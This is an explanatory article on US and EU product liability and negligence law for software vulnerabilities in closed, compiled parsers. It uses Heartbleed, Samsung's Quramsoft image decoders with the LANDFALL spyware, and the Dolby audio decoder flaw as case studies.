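# Liability for software vulnerabilities: whether shipping closed, compiled parsing code can be negligent or unreasonably dangerous

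## Parsers, compiled code and the law of defective products

Liability for software vulnerabilities concerns when a company that ships a program must pay for the harm an attacker does by exploiting a flaw in it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker read, change or disable something they should not. Many dangerous vulnerabilities are in parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming files and messages. Vendors often ship their parsers as closed binaries, which are compiled machine code without the source code, so buyers cannot readily inspect or change them.

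Someone harmed this way in the United States can seek compensation in two main ways. In a negligence claim, they must show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. In a strict product liability claim, they must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union has its own product liability rules. American judges developed both doctrines in cases about things like car crashes and contaminated food, so applying them to a parser first requires understanding what a parser does and how it fails.

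### What a parser does

A photo or a text message arrives as a string of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The parser turns those numbers into something the rest of the program can use, such as a width, a height and a grid of coloured dots. Programmers call a parser for compressed images, audio or video a decoder. Wallach's keynote *Parsers* (2025), given for the US defence research agency DARPA, put parsers at the outer edge of every program's attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider's data gets in. *The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) explains that it isn't practical for programmers to check every assumption on every line, so the rest of the program relies on the parser to reject malformed data. If the parser lets any through, all the later code runs on false assumptions.

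In a hypothetical picture format, every file begins with a two-byte number giving the length of a caption, followed by the caption itself. A valid file might begin with the number 5 and then the letters of "hello". The parser reads the number, sets aside that many bytes of memory (a buffer) and copies the same number of bytes from the file into it.

Suppose the programmer used the number in the length field without checking it. An attacker sends a file that ends right after "hello" but gives the caption's length as 5,000. The parser copies the five letters and then the next 4,995 bytes of memory, which hold other data and may include a password. If the program then sends the caption back to whoever supplied the file, the attacker can read those extra bytes.

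An attacker can also make a program write outside a buffer. Suppose the programmer always set aside 100 bytes for a caption, assuming none would be longer. If the attacker supplies a caption that really is 300 bytes long, the last 200 overwrite whatever sits next to the buffer. If that includes an address the program will later jump to, the attacker controls what the program does next. Checking the stated length against both the number of bytes left in the file and the size of the buffer would stop both attacks.

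An overwrite often crashes the program, and Bratus and colleagues think programmers have grown too used to that outcome. But someone who controls the corrupted memory can chain together fragments of code already in the program to perform almost any computation.

The best-known real case is Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts internet connections. A "heartbeat" is a short message that one computer sends to check that another is still there, and the other must send back an exact copy of its contents. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for these messages, sets out the layout: one byte for the type, two for the length of the contents, then the contents, then at least 16 bytes of padding. The receiver gets the length of the whole message separately. Since the type, length field and padding take up at least 19 bytes, the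 correct length of the contents is at most the total minus 19. The standard requires the receiver to silently discard a message whose stated length is too large.

OpenSSL's code left that comparison out. In its advisory of 7 April, OpenSSL (2014) described the flaw as a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64k of memory, about the largest number two bytes can hold. According to CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, a US government alert, an attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked and collect another 64k each time, possibly including passwords and secret keys.

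Wallach told his audience that hand-written parsers in C or C++, two older programming languages that leave memory checks to the programmer, are "(allegedly)" the source of 80% of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. His slide gives no source for the number, so it should be cited only as an allegation. The same mistake still occurs, however. Wallach also reported 37 bugs in the code that parses two kinds of message in Open5GS, open-source software for running 5G phone networks. Researchers from BAE and Purdue found them by using a language model and program analysis to work out the rules for valid messages, then testing the software with messages that broke those rules. The root cause was code that copied part of a message without first checking its length.

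### What compilation removes

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that a processor runs. *REFORGE* (2026), a paper on testing AI models at reverse engineering, describes four stages for a C program (pre-processing, translation into assembly language, conversion to object code, and linking), each of which discards information that a human reader needs but the processor does not. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), comments and the names of variables and functions are mostly lost, loops and conditions become jumps, and a data structure may survive only as arithmetic on memory locations. The compiler also rearranges the code for speed, for instance by merging one function into another.

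Vendors commonly also "strip" the binary of any remaining names. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows an example from what looks like database software, in which functions with names like deadlock_search become sub_FFB80, a label that a tool generated from the function's address in memory. In the invented picture format, a reader of the source would see a variable named caption_length go straight into a copy, while a reader of the stripped binary sees only some number of bytes being copied and has to work backwards to find out that the number came from a stranger's file. The code is dangerous because it lacks a check, and a missing check is hard to spot among thousands of unlabelled instructions.

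Analysing compiled code without its source is hard but not impossible. Security analysts use decompilers daily to rebuild something like source code from a binary. These tools cannot in general recover the original, because many different source programs compile to the same instructions. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the newer decompilers built on language models and tested leading ones on 45,000 samples. Older decompilers stay close to what the program does, but their output is hard to read. Language models produce more readable output that may subtly change what the program does, which is a problem for an expert who might want to show it to a jury. Results also got worse when the compiler had optimised the code aggressively.

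A buyer with source code can also change the program. OpenSSL told users who could not upgrade at once to recompile the library with heartbeats switched off, which nobody with only a closed binary could have done. But publishing source code does not ensure that bugs are found. Heartbleed was in public code, and so was a length-handling bug in the web server Nginx. Bratus and colleagues say the Nginx bug went unnoticed for over 11 years, even though the same error had been found in a rival server, Apache, in 2002. The Nginx parser ran to more than 2,300 lines of hand-written C, with 272 separate cases for single characters, and they blame the delay on how hard it is to tell which part of that code does what.

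### The LangSec argument

One school of security researchers, known as language-theoretic security or LangSec, thinks bugs like these are predictable. It treats the valid inputs to a program as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings that obey a grammar. For the picture captions, the grammar might be "a two-byte number no greater than 100, then exactly that many bytes". LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* argues that software taking untrusted input can be trustworthy only if its input-handling code acts as a recogniser for such a language, accepting what fits the grammar and rejecting everything else. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, a 2016 paper by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, adds that the grammar should be as simple as possible and that the check must finish before any other code touches the input.

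Programmers instead write most parsers ad hoc, scattering checks through the code wherever they seem necessary and hoping that one of them catches bad input. Momot and colleagues call this "shotgun parsing". When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input and is in a state nobody planned for.

Their other reason comes from the theory of computation. Once a format passes a certain level of complexity, no general procedure can establish that two parsers accept the same inputs, or that a parser matches its specification. Parsers then interpret the same input differently, and attackers exploit the difference. In the Android "Master Key" bugs, the component that verified an app's signature and the component that installed it interpreted the same package differently, so an attacker could get one set of contents approved and another installed.

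To test the idea, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that 35 of them (74.5%) would not have happened if the library's design had avoided the bad patterns in their list. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. This is better evidence than an unsourced figure of 80%, but it covers one library over eighteen months, and LangSec's own advocates decided, in hindsight, which bugs LangSec would have prevented.

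It is also unclear how widely the prescription can apply. Momot and colleagues want input languages to be no more complex than the class called deterministic context-free, and Wallach, who is sympathetic, objects that context-free grammars "can't describe actual formats". *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) describes a similar problem with network messages, where one field may have to match another, for example, and addresses it by running several simple parsers on the same input and combining their results. A vendor whose phone must open any PDF cannot choose a simpler format. The PDF standard is 984 pages long, and a DARPA programme found more than 100 ambiguities in it. The vendor can still choose how to build the parser, and safer methods exist, including tools that generate parsers from a grammar and languages that check memory access by default.

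Bratus and colleagues say that faulting individual developers for failing to validate inputs may be blaming the victim, and Momot and colleagues trace the bugs to "avoidable weaknesses in the development process". A lawyer would notice that both arguments shift blame from the programmer who forgot a check towards the company that decided how its parsers would be written.

### Negligence

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In the United States tort law is mostly state law, and mostly common law, which judges build up case by case, so the answer for a parser may differ between Texas and California. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives four things that a plaintiff, the person suing, must ordinarily prove in negligence:

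1. The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, usually one of reasonable care.
2. The defendant breached it, for instance by acting carelessly.
3. The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Personal injury and property damage normally count. Courts are much less willing to hear claims for purely financial loss.
4. The breach caused the injury. The injury would not have happened without it, and the link between them is direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

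The duty is to take reasonable care, not to write perfect code, so leaving out a length check may be a breach but is not necessarily one.

### Defects and the phrase "unreasonably dangerous"

Strict product liability does not depend on whether the defendant took care. Its classic wording comes from a Restatement, a document peculiar to American law that sets out the common law of a subject as clear rules. Restatements are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. According to The ALI Adviser, the drafters consider what most courts do, recent trends, what fits the wider law and which rule works best, and they may reject the majority rule if they say so. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, notes that law students nonetheless learn to treat Restatements as "highly persuasive", and that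 courts in every US jurisdiction cite them.

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, usually dated to 1965, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". It applies even if the seller took all possible care and even if the victim never bought anything from the seller. The section began as a rule about food. According to an account quoted by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Dippel v. Sciano* (1967), an earlier draft covered only food and products for "intimate bodily use", such as hair dye and soap, but already contained the words "unreasonably dangerous".

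The official comments to section 402A, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, show what "unreasonably dangerous" was meant to cover. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, nor is good butter because it may clog their arteries. The phrase does cover whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil and butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil, because the danger goes beyond what an ordinary consumer would expect. The consumer-expectation test grew out of this standard. Most states adopted section 402A, but not all kept the phrase. Schultz (1974), in *Products Liability*, reports that California's highest court held in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* that a plaintiff need only prove a defect, not that it was unreasonably dangerous. Courts that took this view worried that asking a jury what is "unreasonable" would reintroduce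 negligence.

The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle in a batch. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning defect applies the same test to missing or poor instructions. For the American Law Institute, its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* supersedes section 402A, but states may keep the older rule. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, calls the newer text controversial, partly because it seems to make the plaintiff prove the alternative design.

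A missing length check does not fit neatly into any of these. Every copy of the program has it, and the compiler faithfully translated what the programmers wrote, so design defect is probably the best fit. Yet a plaintiff in a case like Heartbleed could show that the code departed from the published standard and call that a manufacturing defect. The label affects what the plaintiff must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which the casebook reprints, the Supreme Court of Texas required proof of a departure from the maker's specifications or planned output for a manufacturing defect, and of a safer alternative design for a design defect. It added that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect, and that the plaintiff must identify a specific one with competent evidence. A plaintiff whose phone an attacker has taken over would therefore have to find the flaw in a stripped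 binary.

### The order of questions

A claim over a closed parser meets these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is the parser a product at all, and which of the companies between its author and the user has to answer for it?
2. In negligence, did the vendor owe this user care, and did it fall short?
3. In strict liability, was the parser more dangerous than ordinary users would expect, or could the vendor reasonably have used a safer design?
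4. Does withholding the source code add to the fault, or does it only make the fault harder to prove?
5. Did the flaw cause the harm, given that a criminal had to exploit it first?
6. Is the loss of a kind that courts compensate, and did the user give up the claim by accepting the licence terms?

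## Two closed decoders shipped on phones, as test cases

Two decoders preinstalled on phones are useful test cases for these questions. One is part of a set of image libraries written by Quramsoft, a software supplier, and shipped on Samsung phones. The other is the Dolby Unified Decoder, which plays Dolby audio on most Android phones and on iPhones, Windows computers and streaming devices. In both cases, one company wrote the code, others shipped it as a closed binary, and researchers working from the binary found that an attacker could use a malformed file to take control of the decoder. Both are only illustrations, and no court appears to have found either product defective.

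Much of the evidence comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Google sells phones that compete with Samsung's, so Samsung's lawyers might well question the team's motives. In the Dolby case, however, the team criticizes Google just as strongly.

### Quramsoft's image code on Samsung phones

In 2015, ten researchers from Project Zero and other Google security teams spent a week attacking a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge. Silvanovich (2015) reported that they found 11 serious flaws, five of them memory errors in Samsung's own image-processing code. Two of the five required the owner to open a picture in the Gallery app. The other three required only that the phone download a picture, because it scans new media files in the background. Samsung fixed those three in October and promised fixes for the two Gallery flaws in November. The team found the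 media flaws quickly through code review and fuzzing (feeding a program many malformed inputs and recording the failures).

Some of that code came from Quramsoft. In late 2019 the old bug reports led Jurczyk (2020), another Project Zero researcher, to look for the company's libraries on newer phones. While tracing how a Samsung phone opens a picture, he reached Skia, the open-source library that draws nearly everything on an Android screen. The public version of Skia handled nine image formats, and Samsung's compiled copy handled several more, including Qmage, which he had never heard of and could find almost nothing about online.

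Qmage had been part of Skia on all Samsung phones since late 2014. Jurczyk thinks Samsung added it for fixed artwork, such as the icons in its own apps, and not for pictures from strangers. But any app that used Skia to display images would also decode Qmage files. The decoder was written in C and C++. It grew from 425 kB of machine code in a 2017 build to about 908 kB in a September 2019 build. Much of the growth came from a new version of the format, for which Jurczyk never found a genuine file. Samsung also kept the decoders for three older versions, which were near-copies of one another.

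To test the decoder, he took a valid icon and changed the width and height stated at the start of the file. The decoder rejected the file when he raised each from 344 to 345, but the Gallery app crashed when he raised them to 1,368. He wrote that "no decently tested image parser would crash on such an obvious inconsistency". He then sent the altered file to a phone as a picture message, and the Messages app crashed before anyone had opened it. Anyone who knew the phone's number could therefore reach the decoder.

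Jurczyk had only the decoder's binary, so fuzzing it properly took more work. He wrote software to run Samsung's compiled library on ordinary servers, inside an emulator of the phone's processor. Copies of the decoder from some older Samsung phones still contained the programmers' names for functions and data, which helped him. The fuzzer ran for about four weeks in December 2019 and January 2020 and produced 5,218 distinct crashes.

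There were fewer than 5,218 bugs, because one bug can crash a program by several routes, and Jurczyk judged that over 95% of the crashes were not critical. Most were attempts to read a byte or so from somewhere the decoder should not have been reading. In 174 of them, the decoder tried to write to an invalid address, an error that can let an attacker take over a program. He concluded that the decoder had few or no bounds checks on its input, and that probably nobody had ever fuzzed or audited it. He could infer the missing checks from the crashes, but the lack of testing is a guess about what happened inside two companies, and a plaintiff would need their records to prove it.

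Jurczyk reported the crashes to Samsung on 28 January 2020, and Samsung released patches in May for phones still eligible for updates. Meanwhile, he had built a working attack on a Galaxy Note 10+, then one of Samsung's top models. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the owner did not have to touch anything, and it took about 100 minutes on average to gain the same access to the phone as the Messages app. As Jurczyk points out, Android's defences slowed the attack but did not stop it. Without address randomisation, which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, and without limits on restarting apps that keep crashing, a single message would have been enough.

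The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for vulnerability reports, had received no statement from Samsung, according to its notice *Samsung Qmage codec for Android Skia library does not properly validate image* (Hatleback, 2020).

INCIBE's *CVE-2020-25278* (2020), an entry in a Spanish government database, covers further errors in how Quramsoft's code decoded ordinary JPEG pictures. At a security conference, He and Wu (2022), in *The Hidden RCE Surfaces that Control the Droids*, described bugs in its handling of JPEG, GIF, Qmage and DNG files (DNG is a format for unprocessed camera photographs). They also warned that merely receiving an image could make the library run silently in the background. So by 2022 anyone at Samsung who followed security research could have known that the DNG code had contained dangerous bugs and that a stranger's picture could reach it.

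### The LANDFALL spyware

By July 2024 someone was using a flaw in that DNG code to spy on people. In November 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described six malicious DNG files uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The filenames suggested that the pictures had arrived over WhatsApp. The files exploited the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-21042, to install spyware that Unit 42 named LANDFALL.

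A DNG file can include instructions to adjust a picture's layers. At that stage of decoding, a colour picture has three layers, one each for red, green and blue. Project Zero found that Quramsoft's decoder never checked whether the layer named in an instruction existed. If it did not, the decoder altered whatever was in memory where that layer would have been. The code also miscalculated which layer to stop at, a "pretty basic" mistake that Project Zero would have expected normal use or testing to reveal. The team thought either manual review or fuzzing could have found the flaw.

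It is unclear whether victims had to do anything for the attack to work. WhatsApp puts downloaded pictures in the phone's shared media store, and a Samsung service that provides AI features periodically scans the store and decodes what it finds. Unit 42 thought the attack might have been zero-click. Project Zero noted that WhatsApp is not supposed to download pictures from unknown contacts automatically, so the target would probably have had to tap the picture first. Project Zero had no evidence that the attackers could bypass this restriction.

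Unit 42 recovered only part of the spyware, so it inferred LANDFALL's capabilities largely from commands and labels in the component that loads the rest. These suggest that LANDFALL could record calls and microphone audio, track location, and copy photos, contacts and messages. The component listed Galaxy S22, S23 and S24 phones and two folding models as targets. The uploads to VirusTotal suggest possible victims in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco, but Unit 42 could not establish who ran the operation. The likely harm here is surveillance, which fits a tort claim less easily than physical injury or property damage.

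According to Unit 42's timeline, Samsung received a private report of the flaw on 25 September 2024 and patched it in April 2025, more than six months later. Two of the six files date from January and February 2025, so the attackers were apparently still using the flaw about four months after Samsung learned of it. Someone infected in February could complain about the delay, but someone infected the previous July, before the report, would have to base a claim on how Quramsoft wrote the code and how Samsung checked it before shipping.

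Samsung also fixed this flaw without announcing it. According to Project Zero, the fix came in April, but Samsung updated its security bulletin and assigned a CVE number only in September 2025. Some models get security updates quarterly or twice a year, so their owners may have waited longer for the patch. In December Samsung told Project Zero that all phones still entitled to security updates had the patch. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 10 November, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

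The phones had address randomisation and a hardened memory allocator, the software that assigns memory to programs, but Project Zero found that neither hindered the attackers much. Quramsoft's library lacked control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump. Memory tagging, in which the processor checks that a program uses only the memory it is allowed to use, would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

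Samsung patched three more memory flaws in the same library before the end of 2025. WhatsApp had reported one of them, another DNG flaw, in August. The bug tracker of Debian, a free operating system, lists the other two as *CVE-2025-21055* and *CVE-2025-58477*.

| Date | What happened | Who knew what | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Samsung starts shipping Quramsoft's Qmage decoder inside Skia | No sign that either company had tested it against malformed files | Few or no bounds checks |
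| October–November 2015 | Samsung schedules fixes for five flaws in its image code | Samsung knew that downloading a picture could trigger three of them | Background scanning exposed the code |
| 28 January 2020 | Jurczyk reports the Qmage crashes | Samsung knew of thousands of crashing files | Address randomisation and crash limits slowed his attack to 1–2.5 hours |
| May 2020 | Samsung patches Qmage | The flaws became public | Patch for supported phones only |
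| 2022 | He and Wu present their findings | The public could know of flaws in the DNG code | Received pictures still reached it in the background |
| July 2024 | First LANDFALL files appear | The attackers knew of the flaw; no sign that Samsung did | Randomisation and hardened allocator present; control-flow integrity missing |
| 25 September 2024 | Samsung receives a private report | Samsung knew | No patch yet |
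| April 2025 | Samsung patches the flaw | The public did not know until September | Patch adds the missing layer checks |

The published accounts describe reports to Samsung but don't include when Quramsoft heard about any of these flaws. That timing would matter to a claim against Quramsoft.

### The Dolby Unified Decoder

According to Project Zero, Dolby supplies its decoder to most phone makers as a binary "blob" with few internal names left, which is then built into the phone's software. The decoder is mainly used for films and television programmes. Android phones cannot create audio in the formats it decodes, so a genuine voice message is very unlikely to need it.

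An attacker can still send a Dolby file. Google Messages now transcribes incoming audio automatically, so it decodes an attachment before the user opens it, using any decoder on the phone. Anyone who can message the phone's owner can therefore reach a library meant for playing films. Project Zero suggests removing Dolby's decoder and other uncommon ones from this automatic step. Even if Dolby wrote the faulty code, Google exposed it to files from any sender by choosing to decode messages this way.

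The flaw, CVE-2025-54957, is related to the missing length check. A Dolby Digital Plus file can contain blocks of extra data, each with a stated length. The decoder rounds the length up before setting aside memory. If the length is close to the largest number the processor can hold, the result wraps round to a small one, like a car's mileage counter going from 999,999 back to zero. The decoder then sets aside too little memory and writes past the end of it.

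In Heartbleed, the programmers left out a check that the published standard required. Dolby's format also has a public specification, but Project Zero found no limit on this length in it. Dolby (2025) calls the malicious file "valid" in its security advisory, but stresses that someone has to edit it by hand and that Dolby's own tools cannot produce one. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to argue that the decoder departed from the standard, and would do better to challenge its design.

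Ivan Fratric of Project Zero found the flaw in less than two days, but only after the team had spent about three weeks preparing and had reviewed other audio decoders with mixed results. Turning the flaw into a working attack on a Pixel 9 took another eight person-weeks. Project Zero doubts that fuzzing would have found the flaw, so the evidence of carelessness is weaker than it is for Qmage. As far as the team knows, however, Google's own fuzzing of Pixel software did not cover the Dolby decoder.

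The decoder runs in a sandbox, which limits what an attacker who takes it over can reach. To control the whole phone, the researchers needed a second flaw, which they found within a day in the BigWave driver (software that operates a piece of hardware). Unlike LANDFALL, this was a demonstration, so it left no victims who might sue.

Google could have made the attack harder. The Pixel 9's sandbox lacked a filter on which operating system functions the decoder could call, although standard Android includes one and several other phones that Project Zero tested had it. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a month of work for an attacker. Pixel phones have supported memory tagging since the Pixel 8, but it stays off unless the user turns on Advanced Protection mode. The researchers have so far failed to exploit the flaw on Apple's devices, because that version of the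 decoder was compiled with an option that adds a bounds check. This could count against Dolby, since it suggests that a safer version of the same product was already in use.

### How long the Dolby patches took

Dolby learned of the flaw on 26 June 2025. Samsung was the first phone maker to patch it, 139 days later. Pixel owners waited 193 days for a patch, and the flaw was public for the last 82 of them.

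Dolby and Google share the blame for the Pixel delay about equally. Google's Pixel team told Project Zero that it received no fixed binary from Dolby until 8 October, 104 days after the report. Google then took another 89 days to ship the fix. The first delay shows that even a large phone maker may have to wait for its supplier when it has only a closed binary, because it cannot simply correct the arithmetic and recompile. (Fixes had reached ChromeOS, another Google product, on 18 September, and it is unclear why Pixel got them later.) Google was responsible for the second delay. It can update some Android libraries directly through its app store, but Dolby's decoder is not part of Android and has to wait for a full phone update, which may need a mobile carrier's approval.

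Project Zero thinks Dolby's advisory probably contributed. Dolby wrote of a "possible increased risk" if an attacker combined the bug with other known Pixel vulnerabilities. It said the risk on other kinds of device was low and that the bug usually caused a crash or restart. Project Zero had told Dolby from the start that the bug was highly exploitable. It objects that an attacker can take over the decoder with this bug alone, and that even the worst memory errors usually just cause a crash.

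Dolby's point about the sandbox is fair, since an attacker who controls only the decoder does not control the phone. But almost every modern attack needs a second flaw to get further, and Project Zero had told Dolby there was strong evidence that sellers of attack tools already had suitable ones. The advisory is dated 14 October, so it cannot explain what happened in the months before, though Dolby may have told phone makers something privately.

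The companies that shipped the decoder disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Android rated it Moderate because the decoder was in a sandbox, while Samsung rated it Critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54957* (2025) gives it 9.8 out of 10. Android has since changed its scale so that future flaws of this type will count as Critical.

Project Zero describes a "diffusion of responsibility" behind this. Suppliers such as Dolby often think containing the damage from a memory error is largely the phone platform's job, while platforms such as Android rely too heavily on their suppliers' code having no bugs. Each could argue in court that the other was responsible for preventing the harm.

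In May 2026 Project Zero published a follow-up on the newer Pixel 10. The Dolby attack was fairly easy to adapt and worked on phones without the January 2026 patch. The Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver, so the researchers examined a newer driver by the same developers and found a serious flaw after two hours. That driver's source code was public, which had not prevented the flaw but may have helped them find it so quickly. Google rated the flaw High and patched it in 71 days. It was the first Android driver bug reported by that researcher to be fixed within 90 days.

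| Date | What happened | Who knew what | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Dolby writes the decoder; Google, Samsung, Apple and others ship it | No sign that any of them knew of the flaw | Pixel 9: sandbox present, system filter missing, memory tagging off by default. Apple: bounds check present |
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | Dolby knew, and had a warning that it was highly exploitable | No patch |
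| 18 September 2025 | First fixes reach ChromeOS | Google had a fix for one product | Android phones unpatched |
| 8 October 2025 | Pixel team receives fixes from Dolby | Google could start preparing its update | Pixel phones unpatched |
| 14–15 October 2025 | Dolby issues its advisory; Project Zero publishes the flaw | Anyone could know, including attackers | Android phones still unpatched |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung ships its patch | Samsung rated the flaw Critical | Samsung update available |
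| 5 January 2026 | Google ships the Pixel patch | Google had originally rated the flaw Moderate | Pixel update available |
| May 2026 | Project Zero publishes the Pixel 10 attack | The public knew that the attack could be adapted | Works only on phones without the January patch |

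## Whether the code is a product, and who answers for it

A phone is a product, so an injured user can bring a strict liability claim against its maker. American courts disagree about whether the software on the phone is a product too. If it isn't, someone attacked through a decoder cannot bring a strict liability claim against the company that wrote the decoder, and has to prove negligence instead.

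### Why courts disagree about software

Section 402A gave examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but did not define the term. The American Law Institute later defined a product, in section 19 of the Restatement (Third), as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. A decoder is intangible, so a plaintiff normally has to argue that it meets this similarity test.

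The drafters' notes cite only a passing remark about software in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeals case about a book, according to Bexis (2022), who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device makers. The plaintiffs had become severely ill after eating wild mushrooms they gathered with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court ruled for the publisher because the book's ideas were not a product, even if its paper and print might be. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the *Winter* judges thought a chart was like a physical tool, while the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use one. They added that software might be treated like the charts if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

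Sharkey calls this hair-splitting, but the distinction helps a plaintiff suing over a parser. Nobody reads a compiled decoder for its ideas, and the victim of a malicious picture may never look at it. In a contrasting New Jersey case, parents sued over an algorithm that scored how risky it was to release people awaiting trial. According to Duane Morris' *Third Circuit Weighs In On Strict Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, they alleged that it had scored a man too low and that he murdered their son three days after his release. The trial court held that the algorithm was not a product, and the appeals court agreed in 2020. A risk score is advice to a judge, so it is closer to the mushroom book than a decoder is.

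Plaintiffs have done better when code controlled a physical device. In the Alabama case *General Motors v. Johnston* (1992), a faulty computer chip made a pickup truck stall, and a child died in the collision that followed. In the Washington state case *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a software flaw in a heart monitor caused burns to a patient's heart during surgery. Both plaintiffs won, but each could base the claim on a defective truck or monitor, so neither court had to decide whether code alone is a product.

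A federal court in Michigan went further in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation* (2021), a case about a death on an assembly line, and held that the software itself was a product. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) suggested that the ruling might be an outlier. Alexander (2021), a defence lawyer, objected that hardly anyone regards the software supplied for a product as one of its components, or builds it to the standards used for products. That may accurately describe the industry's habits, but a court could see those habits as part of the problem.

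Even if software counts as a product, a plaintiff must still prove that it was defective and that the defect caused harm. Bexis (2023) quotes Michael Rustad, a scholar who favours wider liability, as conceding in 2022 that no reported case had held a software manufacturer strictly liable for defective software.

*On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the law in all fifty states. Lubin found "widespread doctrinal inconsistencies". Some states define a product as something tangible, others define it more broadly, and others leave it undefined. Courts disagree most about software embedded in other things and software that runs in the cloud. It is therefore unsettled whether a decoder inside a phone is a product, although the phone itself is one.

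Sharkey would decide whether software is a product by looking at the reasons for strict liability rather than at whether software is tangible. The Restatement allows courts to do this when the definition gives no clear answer. She thinks mass production matters most, because a company that sells identical copies to millions of people can test the design once and spread the cost of injuries through its prices. Under this approach, off-the-shelf software would be a product, and software written for one client would be a service. Both decoders would easily count as products, since millions of people who never dealt with Dolby or Quramsoft have copies.

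Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, takes nearly the opposite view. He would treat software development as a profession, like medicine or law, and make developers liable for malpractice only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one. He worries mainly that a single bug can cause financial losses to so many people that their claims would ruin the developer. The drawback of his proposal is that, in the Dolby case, phone makers could probably sue Dolby, but a phone's owner, who has no dealings with it, probably could not.

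### Garcia and the rulings of 2026

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida distinguished an app's design from the ideas it conveys. Megan Garcia sued the maker of an AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that it provided a service rather than a product. Some of Garcia's complaints were about what the chatbots had said. Others were about design choices, such as not confirming users' ages and giving the chatbots human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

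A missing bounds check is clearly on the design side of that line. The judge also relied on a Florida ruling against Lyft, the ride-hailing company, in a case alleging that its app distracted a driver who then hit a pedestrian. That claim was about how the app worked, not the ideas in it.

*Garcia* is limited authority, however. The judge was ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts need not follow a trial court. She also cited a recommended ruling that the dating app Grindr was a product, but noted that no judge had adopted it before the parties ended the case. The question remains open even in Florida, where OpenAI has argued in federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

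Rulings reported in 2026 have not settled whether code is a product. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the product liability claims never reached the jury, because the court had already held that social media platforms are services. The court's main reasons were that platforms are intangible and that everyone uses them differently. It also thought negligence was a more flexible way to deal with new technology. Another California court had refused to dismiss similar claims against Snapchat, calling the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy".

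The point about different users is weak when applied to a decoder, because the same missing check affects any two people who have the same phone and software and receive the same malformed file. The remaining objection is that code is intangible, which is weaker when the code comes inside a phone.

Courts also disagree about whether gambling apps are products. Law360's *Product Liability* (2026) reports that early in the year a federal judge in Illinois refused to let the betting company DraftKings ask an appeals court whether a mobile app can be a product. He had already allowed most of the claims against the company to proceed. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), points to one gambling app that was a product in one state but not in another. Another scholar, Mark Geistfeld, makes a more basic criticism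 in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), arguing that courts compare AI systems with tangible products without having explained why tangibility should matter.

### A preinstalled decoder, a downloaded app and a hosted service

The same decoder could reach its users in different ways, and Crowell & Moring's *Is Medical Device Software a “Product”?* suggests that this might affect the result of a product liability claim. US regulators treat medical software the same way whatever it runs on, but a court might not.

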